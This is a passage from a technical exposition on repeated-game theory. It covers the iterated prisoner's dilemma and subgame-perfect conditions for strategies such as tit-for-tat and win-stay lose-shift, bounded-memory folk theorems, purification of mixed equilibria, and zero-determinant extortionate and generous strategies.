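| DD | 1 | 5δ/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ passes all four tests. After CD, TFT requires the player to retaliate, which starts an endless alternation of one-sided defections. If δ is above 2/3, the player does better by ignoring the defection and returning to steady cooperation. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) uses the same alternation to show that two players using TFT can be in a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect.

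In the donation game, all four tests give the same threshold, so TFT is subgame perfect only when δ = c/b. The formula for GTFT helps explain why. Cooperating with a GTFT player costs c now and raises the chance that they cooperate next round by 1 − x, which is worth δb(1 − x). If this gain is greater than c, a player should always cooperate, even when the strategy calls for retaliation. If it is smaller, the player should always defect. A player is willing to follow the strategy after every history only when the two are equal, which happens at the maximum forgiveness, x = 1 − c/(δb). When δ = c/b, this maximum is zero and GTFT becomes TFT.

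WSLS is subgame perfect whenever it is a partner. If the players made different moves in the last round, both should now defect, earn P, and then return to cooperation. A player who cooperates instead earns S and delays the return by a round, so deviating never increases their payoff. If the players made the same move, both should cooperate, and the earlier threshold of (T − R)/(R − P) is enough to deter defection. For the donation game, *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* gives the condition as b ≥ 2c, which is the same threshold without discounting.

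The grim trigger is also subgame perfect once δ reaches its threshold, because nobody gains by cooperating with an opponent who will defect forever. It can sustain cooperation between less patient players than WSLS can, but two players using it don't recover from mistakes as two WSLS players do.

### Partner strategies with a longer memory

In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) find the partner conditions for reactive strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves, using long-run average payoffs. They prove that the opponent always has a deterministic best response that depends only on the opponent's own last n moves. This leaves at most 16 replies to test for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3, most of them redundant.

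For two rounds of memory, let qCD be the probability of cooperating when the opponent cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, with qCC, qDC and qDD defined in the same way. In the donation game, a strategy that opens with cooperation is a partner if and only if

- qCC = 1,
- (qCD + qDC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b), and
- qDD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The middle condition ensures that an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns no more than steady cooperation would give. Over two rounds, the alternator receives b(qCD + qDC) and loses c once, while steady cooperation would give 2(b − c). The last condition comes from making the same comparison for ALLD.

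The well-known strategy tit-for-two-tats, in which a player defects only after two defections in a row, fails this test. Its probabilities are (1, 1, 1, 0), so qCD and qDC average 1, above the limit of 5/6 for b = 3 and c = 1. An alternating opponent never triggers retaliation, so it gains 3 in every round and loses 1 in every second round, averaging 2.5 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. Two-tits-for-tat, in which a player cooperates only if the opponent cooperated in both of the last two rounds, passes easily.

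For strategies that remember three rounds, the opponents to test are ALLD and those that endlessly repeat CD, CCD, CDD or CCDD. Against each of these, the player's average probability of cooperating over the opponent's cycle can be at most 1 − d·c/b, where d is the share of rounds in the cycle in which the opponent defects.

The rule becomes simpler if the player only counts the opponent's defections and ignores their order. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that, for any n, a counting strategy is a partner if and only if it always cooperates when it has no defections in memory and, after k defections in the last n rounds, cooperates with probability at most

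1 − (k/n)·(c/b).

Each remembered defection must therefore lower the maximum chance of cooperation by c/(nb). With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 3, the maximum is 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three.

This is the smallest penalty that removes the gain from defecting. A defection saves the opponent c, then stays in the player's memory for n rounds. In each of those rounds, it lowers the opponent's expected payoff by b × c/(nb) = c/n, for a total of c. With n = 1, the whole penalty falls in the next round, which gives the familiar limit for GTFT. These strategies remain equilibria even if opponents can remember more than n rounds or respond to the order of moves.

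Rare mistakes weaken these results only slightly. Glynatsi and colleagues show that as the error rate approaches zero, almost all of these partner strategies remain approximate equilibria, because any gain from deviating becomes arbitrarily small. At a fixed positive error rate, they can still construct exact cooperative equilibria in the donation game, using strategies that make the opponent indifferent between all replies. GTFT is the only such reactive strategy with one round of memory, but two or more rounds also allow versions that punish a defection after a delay. It is still unknown whether any other reactive strategies can sustain cooperation exactly at a positive error rate.

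## Proofs about the range of outcomes: what one round of memory can and cannot support

Full cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient players can sustain. Suppose two players alternate between CC and DC, so that player 1 defects every second round while player 2 always cooperates. With the usual payoffs, player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads both players to defect forever, a patient player 2 averages 1.5 by following the pattern and about 1 by departing from it. The pattern is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 0.84, even though player 1 exploits player 2 throughout the match.

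The general result is the folk theorem. As *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) states it, Nash equilibria of an infinitely repeated game with little enough discounting can produce any feasible and individually rational payoffs. Payoffs are feasible if some mix of outcomes would give them on average, and individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, one player can average as much as 4.33 while the other gets only 1. Later versions of the theorem also cover subgame-perfect equilibria.

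Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, describe the theorem as marking out the payoffs consistent with players' incentives. It doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. The set is so large because players can respond to the past in any way they like. In a 1981 survey, later revised as *Repeated Games* (1985), Robert Aumann suggested narrowing it by limiting players' memory, which might remove many of the equilibria.

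### Recording history in finely graded actions

This hope fails when players have many actions to choose from. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves that the subgame-perfect folk theorem then holds with one round of memory, provided the players are patient. This is because players can record what happened earlier by slightly changing their actions.

Two players in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 can give any share of full help, with costs and benefits in proportion. They want to take turns helping and, if either deviates, to give almost nothing for five rounds and then start again. A player who remembers one round normally couldn't tell the second round of punishment from the fourth, so the players mark each kind of round with its own small contribution.

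| Kind of round | Player 1 gives | Player 2 gives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's turn to help | 100% | 1% |
| Player 2's turn to help | 1% | 100% |
| Punishment, round 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Punishment, round 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Punishment, round 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After both players give 0.2%, they know that the third round of punishment comes next. Any outcome not in the table restarts the punishment. The marks hardly affect payoffs, since giving 1% lowers a player's own payoff by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.03.

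A player can't escape punishment by faking a normal round, because any two kinds of round differ in both players' contributions and each player controls only their own. For example, if player 1 gives 100% in the second round of punishment, the outcome is (100%, 0.2%), which is not in the table.

But that outcome has two possible explanations. Player 1 may have deviated during the punishment, or player 2 may have given 0.2% instead of 1% when it was player 1's turn to help. The ambiguity doesn't matter if both players face the same punishment. With three players, the third player's contribution would show which explanation is right, so the group could punish the deviator alone. Barlo and colleagues also find that the number of players matters when players are not especially patient. One round of memory can approximately support every payoff that players have strict incentives to maintain if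 there are three or more players, but with two players this requires a common punishment.

### Why two moves leave too little room

In the prisoner's dilemma, CC and DD differ in both players' moves, and so do CD and DC. Every other pair of outcomes differs in only one player's move, so that player alone can turn one into the other. Two players with one round of memory can therefore protect at most two kinds of round from forgery by a single player.

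Steady cooperation needs only two of the four possible outcomes of a round, CC for normal play and DD for punishment. Barlo and Carmona (2004) point out in *Time Dependent Bounded Recall Strategies Are Enough to Play the Discounted Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that one round of memory is enough to sustain cooperation, using the grim trigger (1, 0, 0, 0). Under this strategy, a player cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. In the textbook version, players check that nobody has ever defected, which requires remembering the whole history.

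One round of memory cannot support the pattern that gave player 1 an average of 4. To follow it, player 2 must cooperate after both CC and DC. Player 1 can then defect in every round and earn 5, because player 2 remembers only the last round and cannot tell an extra defection from a permitted one.

Taking turns defecting fails for a different reason. The pair uses both CD and DC for normal play, so either player can end a punishment by producing one of them. If they punish with DD, for example, a player can cooperate once and restart the alternation. That player's payoff falls by 1 in that round, but their average rises from 1 to about 2.5, so a patient player would not carry out the punishment. A deterministic pair can continue after CC and DD in 16 ways, and in all of them someone gains by deviating after some outcome if δ is above 1/4. The self-alternators in Stewart and Plotkin's classification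 are Nash equilibria, which do not have to rule out profitable deviations after every outcome.

Two deterministic strategies that remember one round end up in a cycle that includes each of the four outcomes at most once. They can therefore produce at most 15 different combinations of long-run average payoffs, whereas the folk theorem covers a continuous range.

In other games with few actions, limiting memory to one round can rule out even more outcomes. Barlo and colleagues construct games with a subgame-perfect payoff that players cannot obtain with one round of memory, and these examples do not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. In some games, one-round equilibria support no efficient payoff, even with δ close to 1. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without hurting another. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because steady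 cooperation is efficient and one round of memory is enough to sustain it.

### Longer but finite memories

Remembering more rounds does not solve the problem by itself. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, consider players who take turns defecting, remember M rounds, and both defect whenever those rounds don't fit the pattern. If only the oldest remembered round doesn't fit, the strategy requires both to defect, but the player whose turn it would be to cooperate can cooperate instead. The bad round then drops out of memory and the alternation resumes. Changing the strategy to let the alternation resume at that point moves the problem one round earlier. Repeating this change would eventually remove all punishment, however large M is.

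The solution is to include a signal in normal play. To approximate taking turns, for example, two players can repeat a cycle of CC, CC, DD, ten rounds of DC and ten rounds of CD. Once they have seen CC twice in a row, they know where they are in the cycle and can ignore everything earlier. Neither player can fake this signal alone during mutual defection, because turning DD into CC takes both players. The DD that follows the signal prevents a player from extending it unnoticed. After a deviation, both defect until they remember nothing but mutual defection, and then they start the cycle again.

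This cycle lasts 23 rounds and pays each player 2.48 on average. If each player defects for 50 rounds instead of ten, the cycle lasts 103 rounds and pays 2.495. The order of outcomes barely matters to very patient players, so they can approximate other payoffs by changing how often each outcome occurs.

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, prove that such constructions work for any number of players and any finite set of actions, under mild conditions on the payoffs. The memory required depends on how accurate the approximation must be, but not on which payoff the players want. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) relies on this theorem in a study of learning algorithms with finite recall.

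Mailath and Olszewski reach a similar result more simply by letting strategies depend on the date. They call this "bounded recall" and reserve "bounded memory" for strategies that ignore the date. In the prisoner's dilemma, players could use every tenth round as an announcement, in which both cooperate if the normal pattern should continue and both defect if it should not. Again, no player can fake the announcement alone, but both must know which rounds are announcements.

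Mailath and Olszewski's strategies for steady cooperation don't depend on the round number. Players respond to any deviation with L rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. With L = 1, this is WSLS. With L = 2, a player cooperates if the last two rounds were CC twice, DD twice, or DD and then CC, and defects otherwise. The second round of punishment lowers the smallest δ that supports cooperation from 1 to 0.62 with the usual payoffs.

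The date also makes exact results possible. Barlo and Carmona prove that for any δ there is some M such that strategies that depend only on the last M rounds and the date can support every deterministic subgame-perfect path in the prisoner's dilemma. Except when both players defect from the start, no equilibrium path can include a very long run of defections by one player, because the other would not keep cooperating, so players can recognize a long enough run as a punishment. In their example, with T = 4 and the other payoffs as usual, the inequalities in the proof imply that 70 rounds of memory are enough when δ = 0.9.

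Aumann's idea works better with additional assumptions. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, study games in which one outcome is best for both players. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows a fixed strategy with bounded recall, all deterministic equilibria give payoffs close to that outcome's. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because each player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates.

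Another approach limits players to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Abreu and Rubinstein found that this rules out some of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows, as *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) recounts. The same paper proves that the full set is possible again if memory has a small cost and players can randomise.

### Equilibria that keep both players indifferent

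Randomising gives players with one round of memory more options. In a fully mixed equilibrium, both players cooperate with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 after every outcome. A player who strictly preferred one move would always choose it, so each must make the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round.

Let VC be the opponent's discounted average payoff from now on if the player cooperates in this round, and VD the same payoff if the player defects. For the opponent to be indifferent, the player must use

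- pCC = 1 − k(R − VC),
- pCD = 1 − k(T − VC),
- pDC = k(VD − S), and
- pDD = k(VD − P),

where k = (1 − δ)/(δ(VC − VD)).

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, setting VC = 2.5 and VD = 1.5 gives (17/18, 13/18, 3/18, 1/18). An opponent who defects against a cooperating player earns 5 now instead of 3, but the player's chance of cooperating next round falls from 17/18 to 13/18, which lowers the opponent's later payoffs by exactly as much as the defection gained. Whatever the opponent does, the opponent therefore earns 2.5 if the player opens with cooperation and 1.5 if the player opens with defection. This makes the strategy an equalizer, and two players using it are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium because the indifference holds after every history.

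Patient players can construct an equilibrium in fully mixed strategies that remember one round for any pair of payoffs strictly between P and R. Neither player can get more than R, because that would require pCC to be greater than 1. These equilibria therefore exclude the cases in which one player exploits the other.

These equilibria are especially useful when players observe each other's moves privately and with error. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and player 1 sees a defection. Player 1 should conclude that they probably misread player 2's move. Player 2 doesn't know about the misreading and still expects cooperation, so player 1 has no reason to punish. But players have no reason to cooperate if apparent defections go unpunished.

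Indifference avoids this problem. If a player misreads the opponent's move in 5% of rounds, changing the four probabilities to about 0.957, 0.710, 0.173 and 0.049 keeps the average response to each actual move the same as before, so the opponent remains indifferent. With these values of VC and VD, the adjustment works as long as the player misreads no more than one move in six. Neither player has to guess what the other saw, because every reply is equally good in either case.

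*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 2002) uses this kind of indifference to show that cooperation can survive private errors. An earlier version (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) shows that players can obtain every feasible, individually rational payoff in equilibrium when they are patient and errors are rare. Its strategies are randomising finite automata, which can store more than the last outcome.

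Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) generalised the method in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the player believes about what the others have seen. They found that such strategies support many payoffs but do not produce a full folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even as errors disappear.

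Indifference also requires a precise discount factor. Against the strategy (17/18, 13/18, 3/18, 1/18), an opponent with δ = 0.95 would no longer be indifferent and would strictly prefer to cooperate. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria in which the same strategies remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. When players observe each other privately and their errors are independent, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

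### The purification objection

An indifferent player has no reason to choose the particular probabilities that a mixed equilibrium requires. The usual defence, from John Harsanyi, is that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood or a small inconvenience that others can't see. Each player then strictly prefers one action in almost every round, but looks random to everyone else. Game theorists call a mixed equilibrium purifiable if equilibria of the game with these variations approach it as the variations shrink.

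Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested Ely and Välimäki's equilibria with one round of memory by adding an independent private shock to each player's payoff in every round. For almost all distributions of the shocks, none of these equilibria is the limit, as the shocks shrink to zero, of equilibria with one round of memory in the game with shocks.

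The strategy (17/18, 13/18, 3/18, 1/18) illustrates the difficulty. The table gives each player's probability of cooperating after each outcome when both use this strategy, ordered by player 2's probability.

| Last outcome | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| CD | 3/18 | 13/18 |
| DC | 13/18 | 3/18 |
| CC | 17/18 | 17/18 |

In the disturbed game, player 1 cooperates if the advantage of cooperating is larger than that round's shock. The last outcome can affect this advantage only through player 2's current chance of cooperating, because player 2's later behaviour will depend on the current round, not the previous one. The advantage is a linear function of that chance, so as player 2's chance of cooperating rises, player 1's must rise throughout, fall throughout or stay the same. In the table, player 1's chance rises, falls and rises again, which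 no distribution of shocks can produce.

The same argument rules out GTFT at its maximum forgiveness, which is the only level at which it is subgame perfect in the donation game. It does not rule out WSLS where players strictly prefer to follow it, because a small enough shock cannot outweigh a strict preference. Players have this strict preference, for example, when b = 3, c = 1 and δ is above 1/2.

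A longer memory removes the obstacle. If player 2's next move can also depend on the round before last, player 2 can slightly reward or punish what player 1 does after each outcome. Player 1 then has a reason to cooperate more often after CD than after DC. But player 2 also needs a reason to give those rewards, which can come from responses that depend on still earlier rounds, and so on. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that if strategies in the disturbed game can use infinite memory, every fully mixed equilibrium is purifiable.

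## Proofs about control: one-round strategies that tie the two players' payoffs together

An equalizer player fixes the opponent's long-run payoff, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that equalizers belong to a larger family of memory-one strategies. These strategies let a player choose a linear equation and force the two players' payoffs to satisfy it. With some of these equations, the player takes most of the gains from cooperation, and the opponent still does best by cooperating in every round.

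### The payoff formula as a determinant

The stationary distribution v satisfies vM = v, or v(M − I) = 0, so the determinant of M − I is zero. Deleting the last column of M − I and the row for one outcome leaves a three-by-three matrix. By Cramer's rule, the entry of v for that outcome is, up to a common factor, the determinant of this matrix, with a sign that alternates from row to row.

Now take any four numbers f = (fCC, fCD, fDC, fDD), one for each outcome. Their average over the match is proportional to the determinant of M − I with f in place of the last column. Adding the first column to the second and third does not change a determinant, and it produces this matrix:

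| Last outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | pCC·qCC − 1 | pCC − 1 | qCC − 1 | fCC |
| CD | pCD·qDC | pCD − 1 | qDC | fCD |
| DC | pDC·qCD | pDC | qCD − 1 | fDC |
| DD | pDD·qDD | pDD | qDD | fDD |

The second column contains only player 1's probabilities. In M, the first column gives the chance that both players cooperate next, and the second gives the chance that only player 1 does. Their sum is player 1's total chance of cooperating, which does not depend on player 2's strategy. For the same reason, the third column contains only player 2's probabilities.

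D(f) denotes the determinant of this matrix. Player 1's average payoff is π1 = D(R, S, T, P)/D(1, 1, 1, 1), and player 2's is π2 = D(R, T, S, P)/D(1, 1, 1, 1). The denominator makes the shares of the four outcomes add up to 1. Because a determinant is linear in each column, any combination απ1 + βπ2 + γ is also a ratio with this denominator, and column 4 of its numerator contains the same combination of payoffs.

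A determinant with two equal columns is zero. Player 1 can make columns 2 and 4 equal by choosing

- pCC = 1 + αR + βR + γ,
- pCD = 1 + αS + βT + γ,
- pDC = αT + βS + γ, and
- pDD = αP + βP + γ.

Then απ1 + βπ2 + γ = 0 whatever strategy player 2 uses, which is why player 1's strategy is called a "zero-determinant strategy". The only restriction is that all four numbers must lie between 0 and 1.

Substituting these four probabilities into Akin's identity gives the same equation in one step. The identity also holds for opponents with any length of memory, whereas Press and Dyson's formula assumes two memory-one players, and extending it to opponents with longer memories requires a separate theorem.

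Few strategies are zero-determinant, because player 1 chooses only three constants, and these determine all four probabilities. With the usual payoffs, the probabilities must satisfy 3pCC − 2pCD − 2pDC + pDD = 1 (Wang and Lin, 2017, *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). TFT satisfies this condition, but WSLS and the grim trigger do not, because the left side is 4 for WSLS and 3 for the grim trigger.

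### Setting the opponent's payoff

If α = 0, the equation involves only π2, so player 1 fixes player 2's payoff. Player 1 chooses pCC and pDD, and these determine the other two probabilities. With the usual payoffs, pCD = 2pCC − pDD − 1 and pDC = (1 − pCC + 3pDD)/2. Player 2 then earns

π2 = [(1 − pCC)·P + pDD·R] / [(1 − pCC) + pDD],

which is a weighted average of P and R. By choosing pCC close to 1 and pDD close to 0, player 1 can make it any value from P to R.

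For example, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) fixes player 2's payoff at 2. If player 2 always cooperates, two thirds of rounds end in CC and one third in DC, so player 2 averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If player 2 always defects, a quarter of rounds end in CD and the rest in DD, so player 2 averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. Player 1's payoff varies, from 3.67 in the first case to 0.75 in the second.

No strategy can force the opponent's payoff outside the range from P to R, because an opponent who always defects earns at least P and an opponent who always cooperates earns at most R.

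A similar comparison shows why player 1 cannot fix their own payoff. Player 1 earns at most P against ALLD and at least R against ALLC, so their payoff cannot be the same against both. In Press and Dyson's algebra, setting β = 0 requires pCD to be at least 1 and pDC to be at most 0. Only Repeat meets this requirement, and for Repeat the equation reduces to 0 = 0.

Hilbe and colleagues point out that Boerlijst and coauthors had already found payoff-fixing strategies in 1997 by a different method. Press and Dyson add that player 1 can change the fixed value over time. For instance, player 1 could raise it when player 2's last 1,000 moves have some arbitrary property, which would train an adapting opponent to make moves with that property. Two players who know about these strategies could also agree to fix each other's payoff at R. Neither would then gain by defecting, because neither could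 affect their own payoff.

### Extortion

An extortioner makes their own surplus over P a multiple χ of the opponent's surplus:

π1 − P = χ(π2 − P), with χ greater than 1.

With the usual payoffs, this requires

- pCC = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1),
- pCD = 1 − φ(4χ + 1),
- pDC = φ(χ + 4), and
- pDD = 0.

φ can take any value above 0 and up to 1/(4χ + 1). It affects how quickly the extortioner responds but not the relation between the payoffs. For χ = 3, the upper limit is 1/13, and half of that, φ = 1/26, gives Press and Dyson's example, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

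Suppose the opponent always cooperates, so that only CC and DC occur. Let x be the share of rounds that end in CC. Then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over P are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one. The extortioner exploits the opponent in the strict sense, since it averages more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

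The opponent's best response to an extortioner is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner's strategy confines the two players' payoffs to a line on which both rise together. If the opponent always cooperates, the only possible outcomes are CC and DC (extortioner's move first), and mixtures of these lie on the outer edge of the feasible payoffs. Full cooperation therefore puts the payoffs at the end of the line where both are highest.

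| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's highest payoff | Opponent's highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TFT) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1 |

TFT is the fair case, with χ = 1 and φ = 1/5. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33, the most one player can earn under the folk theorem. But the opponent's gain from cooperating approaches zero, so the opponent has little reason to cooperate.

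### Opponents who adapt and opponents who hold out

Many opponents don't calculate a best response. Instead, they make small changes and keep those that raise their payoff, which Press and Dyson call being "evolutionary". Against the factor-3 extortioner, even an opponent who starts with ALLD has a reason to begin cooperating. Cooperating once after mutual defection costs the opponent 1. If the opponent then goes back to defecting, the extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which it cooperates, it does so again with probability 1/2. The opponent therefore gets an average of 7/13 rounds of defecting while the extortioner cooperates, each worth 4 more than mutual defection. The expected net gain is 28/13 − 1, or about 1.15.

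To see where such changes lead, Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who made small changes to its strategy that raised its own payoff against an extortioner with χ = 5. They varied how easily the opponent could change each of its four probabilities. In every run the opponent ended up at 1.59 and the extortioner at 3.94, their payoffs when the opponent always cooperates. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens, and it may not if 2P is greater than T + S, because an opponent who starts with ALLD then lowers its own payoff by beginning to cooperate.

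An opponent may have reason to resist if it thinks the extortioner might respond. Always defecting lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An opponent who refuses for 100 rounds loses about 91. If the extortioner then switches to a fair strategy, the opponent gets 1.09 more per round than it did under extortion and recovers the loss after 84 rounds.

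Refusal works only if the extortioner might change strategy in response. Against someone who has fixed a strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", the opponent can do no better than cooperate. Extortion therefore depends on the extortioner committing to the strategy. An extortioner facing ALLC could earn 5 a round by switching to ALLD, so extortion and ALLC are not in equilibrium.

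According to Hilbe and colleagues, economists were less impressed by the discovery than others, because the folk theorem already allows very unequal divisions. But the folk theorem assumes the opponent wants to maximise their payoff. A zero-determinant strategy enforces its equation against any opponent, even a confused or spiteful one, although it can't make that opponent cooperate.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each player's surplus must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each player earns only P. Both strategies have pDD = 0, so once both players defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. Either player would earn 1.91 instead of 1 by switching to ALLC. Extortioners therefore do poorly once they become common, which limits how far they can spread in an evolving population.

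### Rival strategies

Every extortionate strategy is a rival, so it never earns less than the opponent in the long run. Hilbe and colleagues call rivals competitive, and Wang and Lin call them invincible. A memory-one strategy with pCD below 1 is a rival if and only if

- pDD = 0, and
- pCD + pDC ≤ 1.

Akin's identity shows why these conditions are sufficient. The difference between the players' payoffs is π1 − π2 = (T − S)(vDC − vCD), so player 1 only needs DC to be at least as common as CD. With pDD = 0, the identity becomes

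pDC·vDC = (1 − pCC)·vCC + (1 − pCD)·vCD.

The right side is at least (1 − pCD)·vCD. Since pDC is at most 1 − pCD, the left side is at most (1 − pCD)·vDC. Dividing by 1 − pCD gives vDC ≥ vCD.

Two opponents show that the conditions are also necessary. If pDD is above 0, ALLD outscores the player, because the player sometimes cooperates and ALLD never does. If pDD = 0 but pCD + pDC is above 1, an opponent using (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection, outscores the player.

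Players with pCD = 1 need separate treatment because they can keep cooperating with a defector forever. Without them, the two conditions leave the same four deterministic rules that Murase and colleagues found.

The conditions for a partner include the payoffs, while those for a rival do not, because a partner keeps the opponent from earning more than R, whereas a rival ensures only that it never earns less than the opponent. A partner may still earn less than its opponent, as GTFT does against ALLD, and a rival may leave both players with P, as two ALLD players do.

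A strategy can be both, and *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) calls such strategies "friendly rivals". When players never make mistakes, examples include TFT and trigger strategies. With the usual payoffs, the memory-one friendly rivals cooperate in the first round and have the form (1, a, b, 0), where a + b is at most 1 and a is below 1.

Mistakes undermine this combination. If two players use the same friendly rival and only one of them defected in the last round, they return to CC with probability ab and move to DD with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The second probability is at least as large as the first when a + b ≤ 1. The players leave CC and DD equally rarely, since leaving either requires a mistake. The pair therefore cooperates in at most half of all moves over a long match.

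No memory-one strategy is both a partner and a rival when δ is below 1. Hilbe and colleagues prove that a rival in a discounted game must open with defection and satisfy pDD = 0 and δ(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1. A partner must open with cooperation, so it falls behind ALLD by T − S in the first round and can never make up the difference.

### Generous strategies

A generous zero-determinant strategy uses R as the reference point instead of P:

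R − π1 = χ(R − π2), with χ greater than 1.

If the players fall short of full cooperation, the generous player loses χ times as much as the opponent. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy is (1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11). The table compares it with the factor-3 extortioner. The generous player and all its opponents except ALLD and the coin tosser cooperate in the first round.

| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Generous player earns | Opponent earns |
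|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| WSLS | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss every round | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.23 |
| A copy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The extortioner always earns at least as much as its opponent. The generous player never earns more than its opponent, yet it earns more than the extortioner does in three of the six matches, including the one where each strategy plays a copy of itself. The extortioner exploits only ALLC. It also outscores WSLS and the coin tosser, but earns less against them than it would from mutual cooperation.

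Both strategies give the opponent a reason to cooperate, because the two players' payoffs rise together. An opponent who cooperates fully receives 3 against the generous strategy, compared with 1.91 against the other. Hilbe and colleagues show that every generous strategy is a partner.

### Control in shorter matches

In discounted games, a player can still enforce exact linear relations, but the first move now matters. An extortioner must defect first, and a generous player must cooperate first. Players also need enough future rounds to correct any departure from the target. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) derives the lowest discount factors for equalizers, extortioners and generous players.

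Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, extended these thresholds to strategies with any memory. With the usual payoffs, their formula for both extortionate and generous strategies simplifies to

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

For χ = 3, the threshold is 9/13 (about 0.69), or an average of 3.25 rounds. It falls towards 1/2 as χ grows, so a player needs less patience to enforce a more unequal division of payoffs.

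To see why, consider a running total for an extortioner with factor 3. Each round adds three times the opponent's surplus over P and subtracts the extortioner's own. To enforce the relation, the extortioner must make the expected discounted total zero.

| Outcome | Entry for χ = 3 | Entry for equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +4 | 0 |
| CD | +13 | +5 |
| DC | −7 | −5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

At the threshold discount factor of 9/13, the extortioner opens with defection and uses (1, 0, 7/9, 0). If the opponent cooperates in the first round, the account stands at −7. If the opponent then defects, the extortioner cooperates with probability 7/9, which adds 13 to the account. After discounting by 9/13, the expected correction is 7, which cancels the deficit. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the correction comes more slowly, through CC rounds worth 4 each. An opponent who always cooperates still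 earns 1.91.

A player trying to enforce equal payoffs cannot make such corrections. If the opponent defects against a cooperating player and both players then keep defecting, the opponent stays 5 points ahead, because mutual defection pays both the same. In an endless match, a single lead of 5 has no effect on the average payoff, so TFT equalises payoffs. With discounting, the lead still counts, so ALLD outscores TFT. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy, however long its memory, can enforce equal payoffs in a discounted prisoner's dilemma.

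In larger groups, one player can similarly tie their own payoff to a weighted average of everyone else's, as Govaert and Cao (2019) show in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*. The possible relations depend on the size of the group as well as the discount factor and the player's first move.

### How much memory control requires

Zero-determinant strategies remember one round, which leaves open whether a player with a longer memory could enforce more. Ichinose and Masuda found only one other way for a memory-one strategy to enforce a linear relation, which is to cooperate with the same probability in every round. Such a player ignores the opponent, so the two payoffs always lie on the line between the results against ALLC and ALLD. For example, ALLD enforces π1 + 4π2 = 5.

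Dimou and McAvoy prove that if any strategy, however long its memory, can enforce a relation between expected payoffs, then what they call a reactive learning strategy can enforce it too. A reactive learning strategy uses only the opponent's last move and the player's own last probability of cooperating.

A reactive learning strategy uses the player's own probability of cooperating in the last round, whereas a standard memory-one strategy uses the move the player actually made. It can therefore respond differently after cooperating with probability 0.9 than after cooperating with probability 0.2, which a memory-one strategy can't do. The probability can also carry information from much earlier rounds, because each round's value depends on the one before. The theorem therefore doesn't show that standard memory-one strategies can enforce everything.

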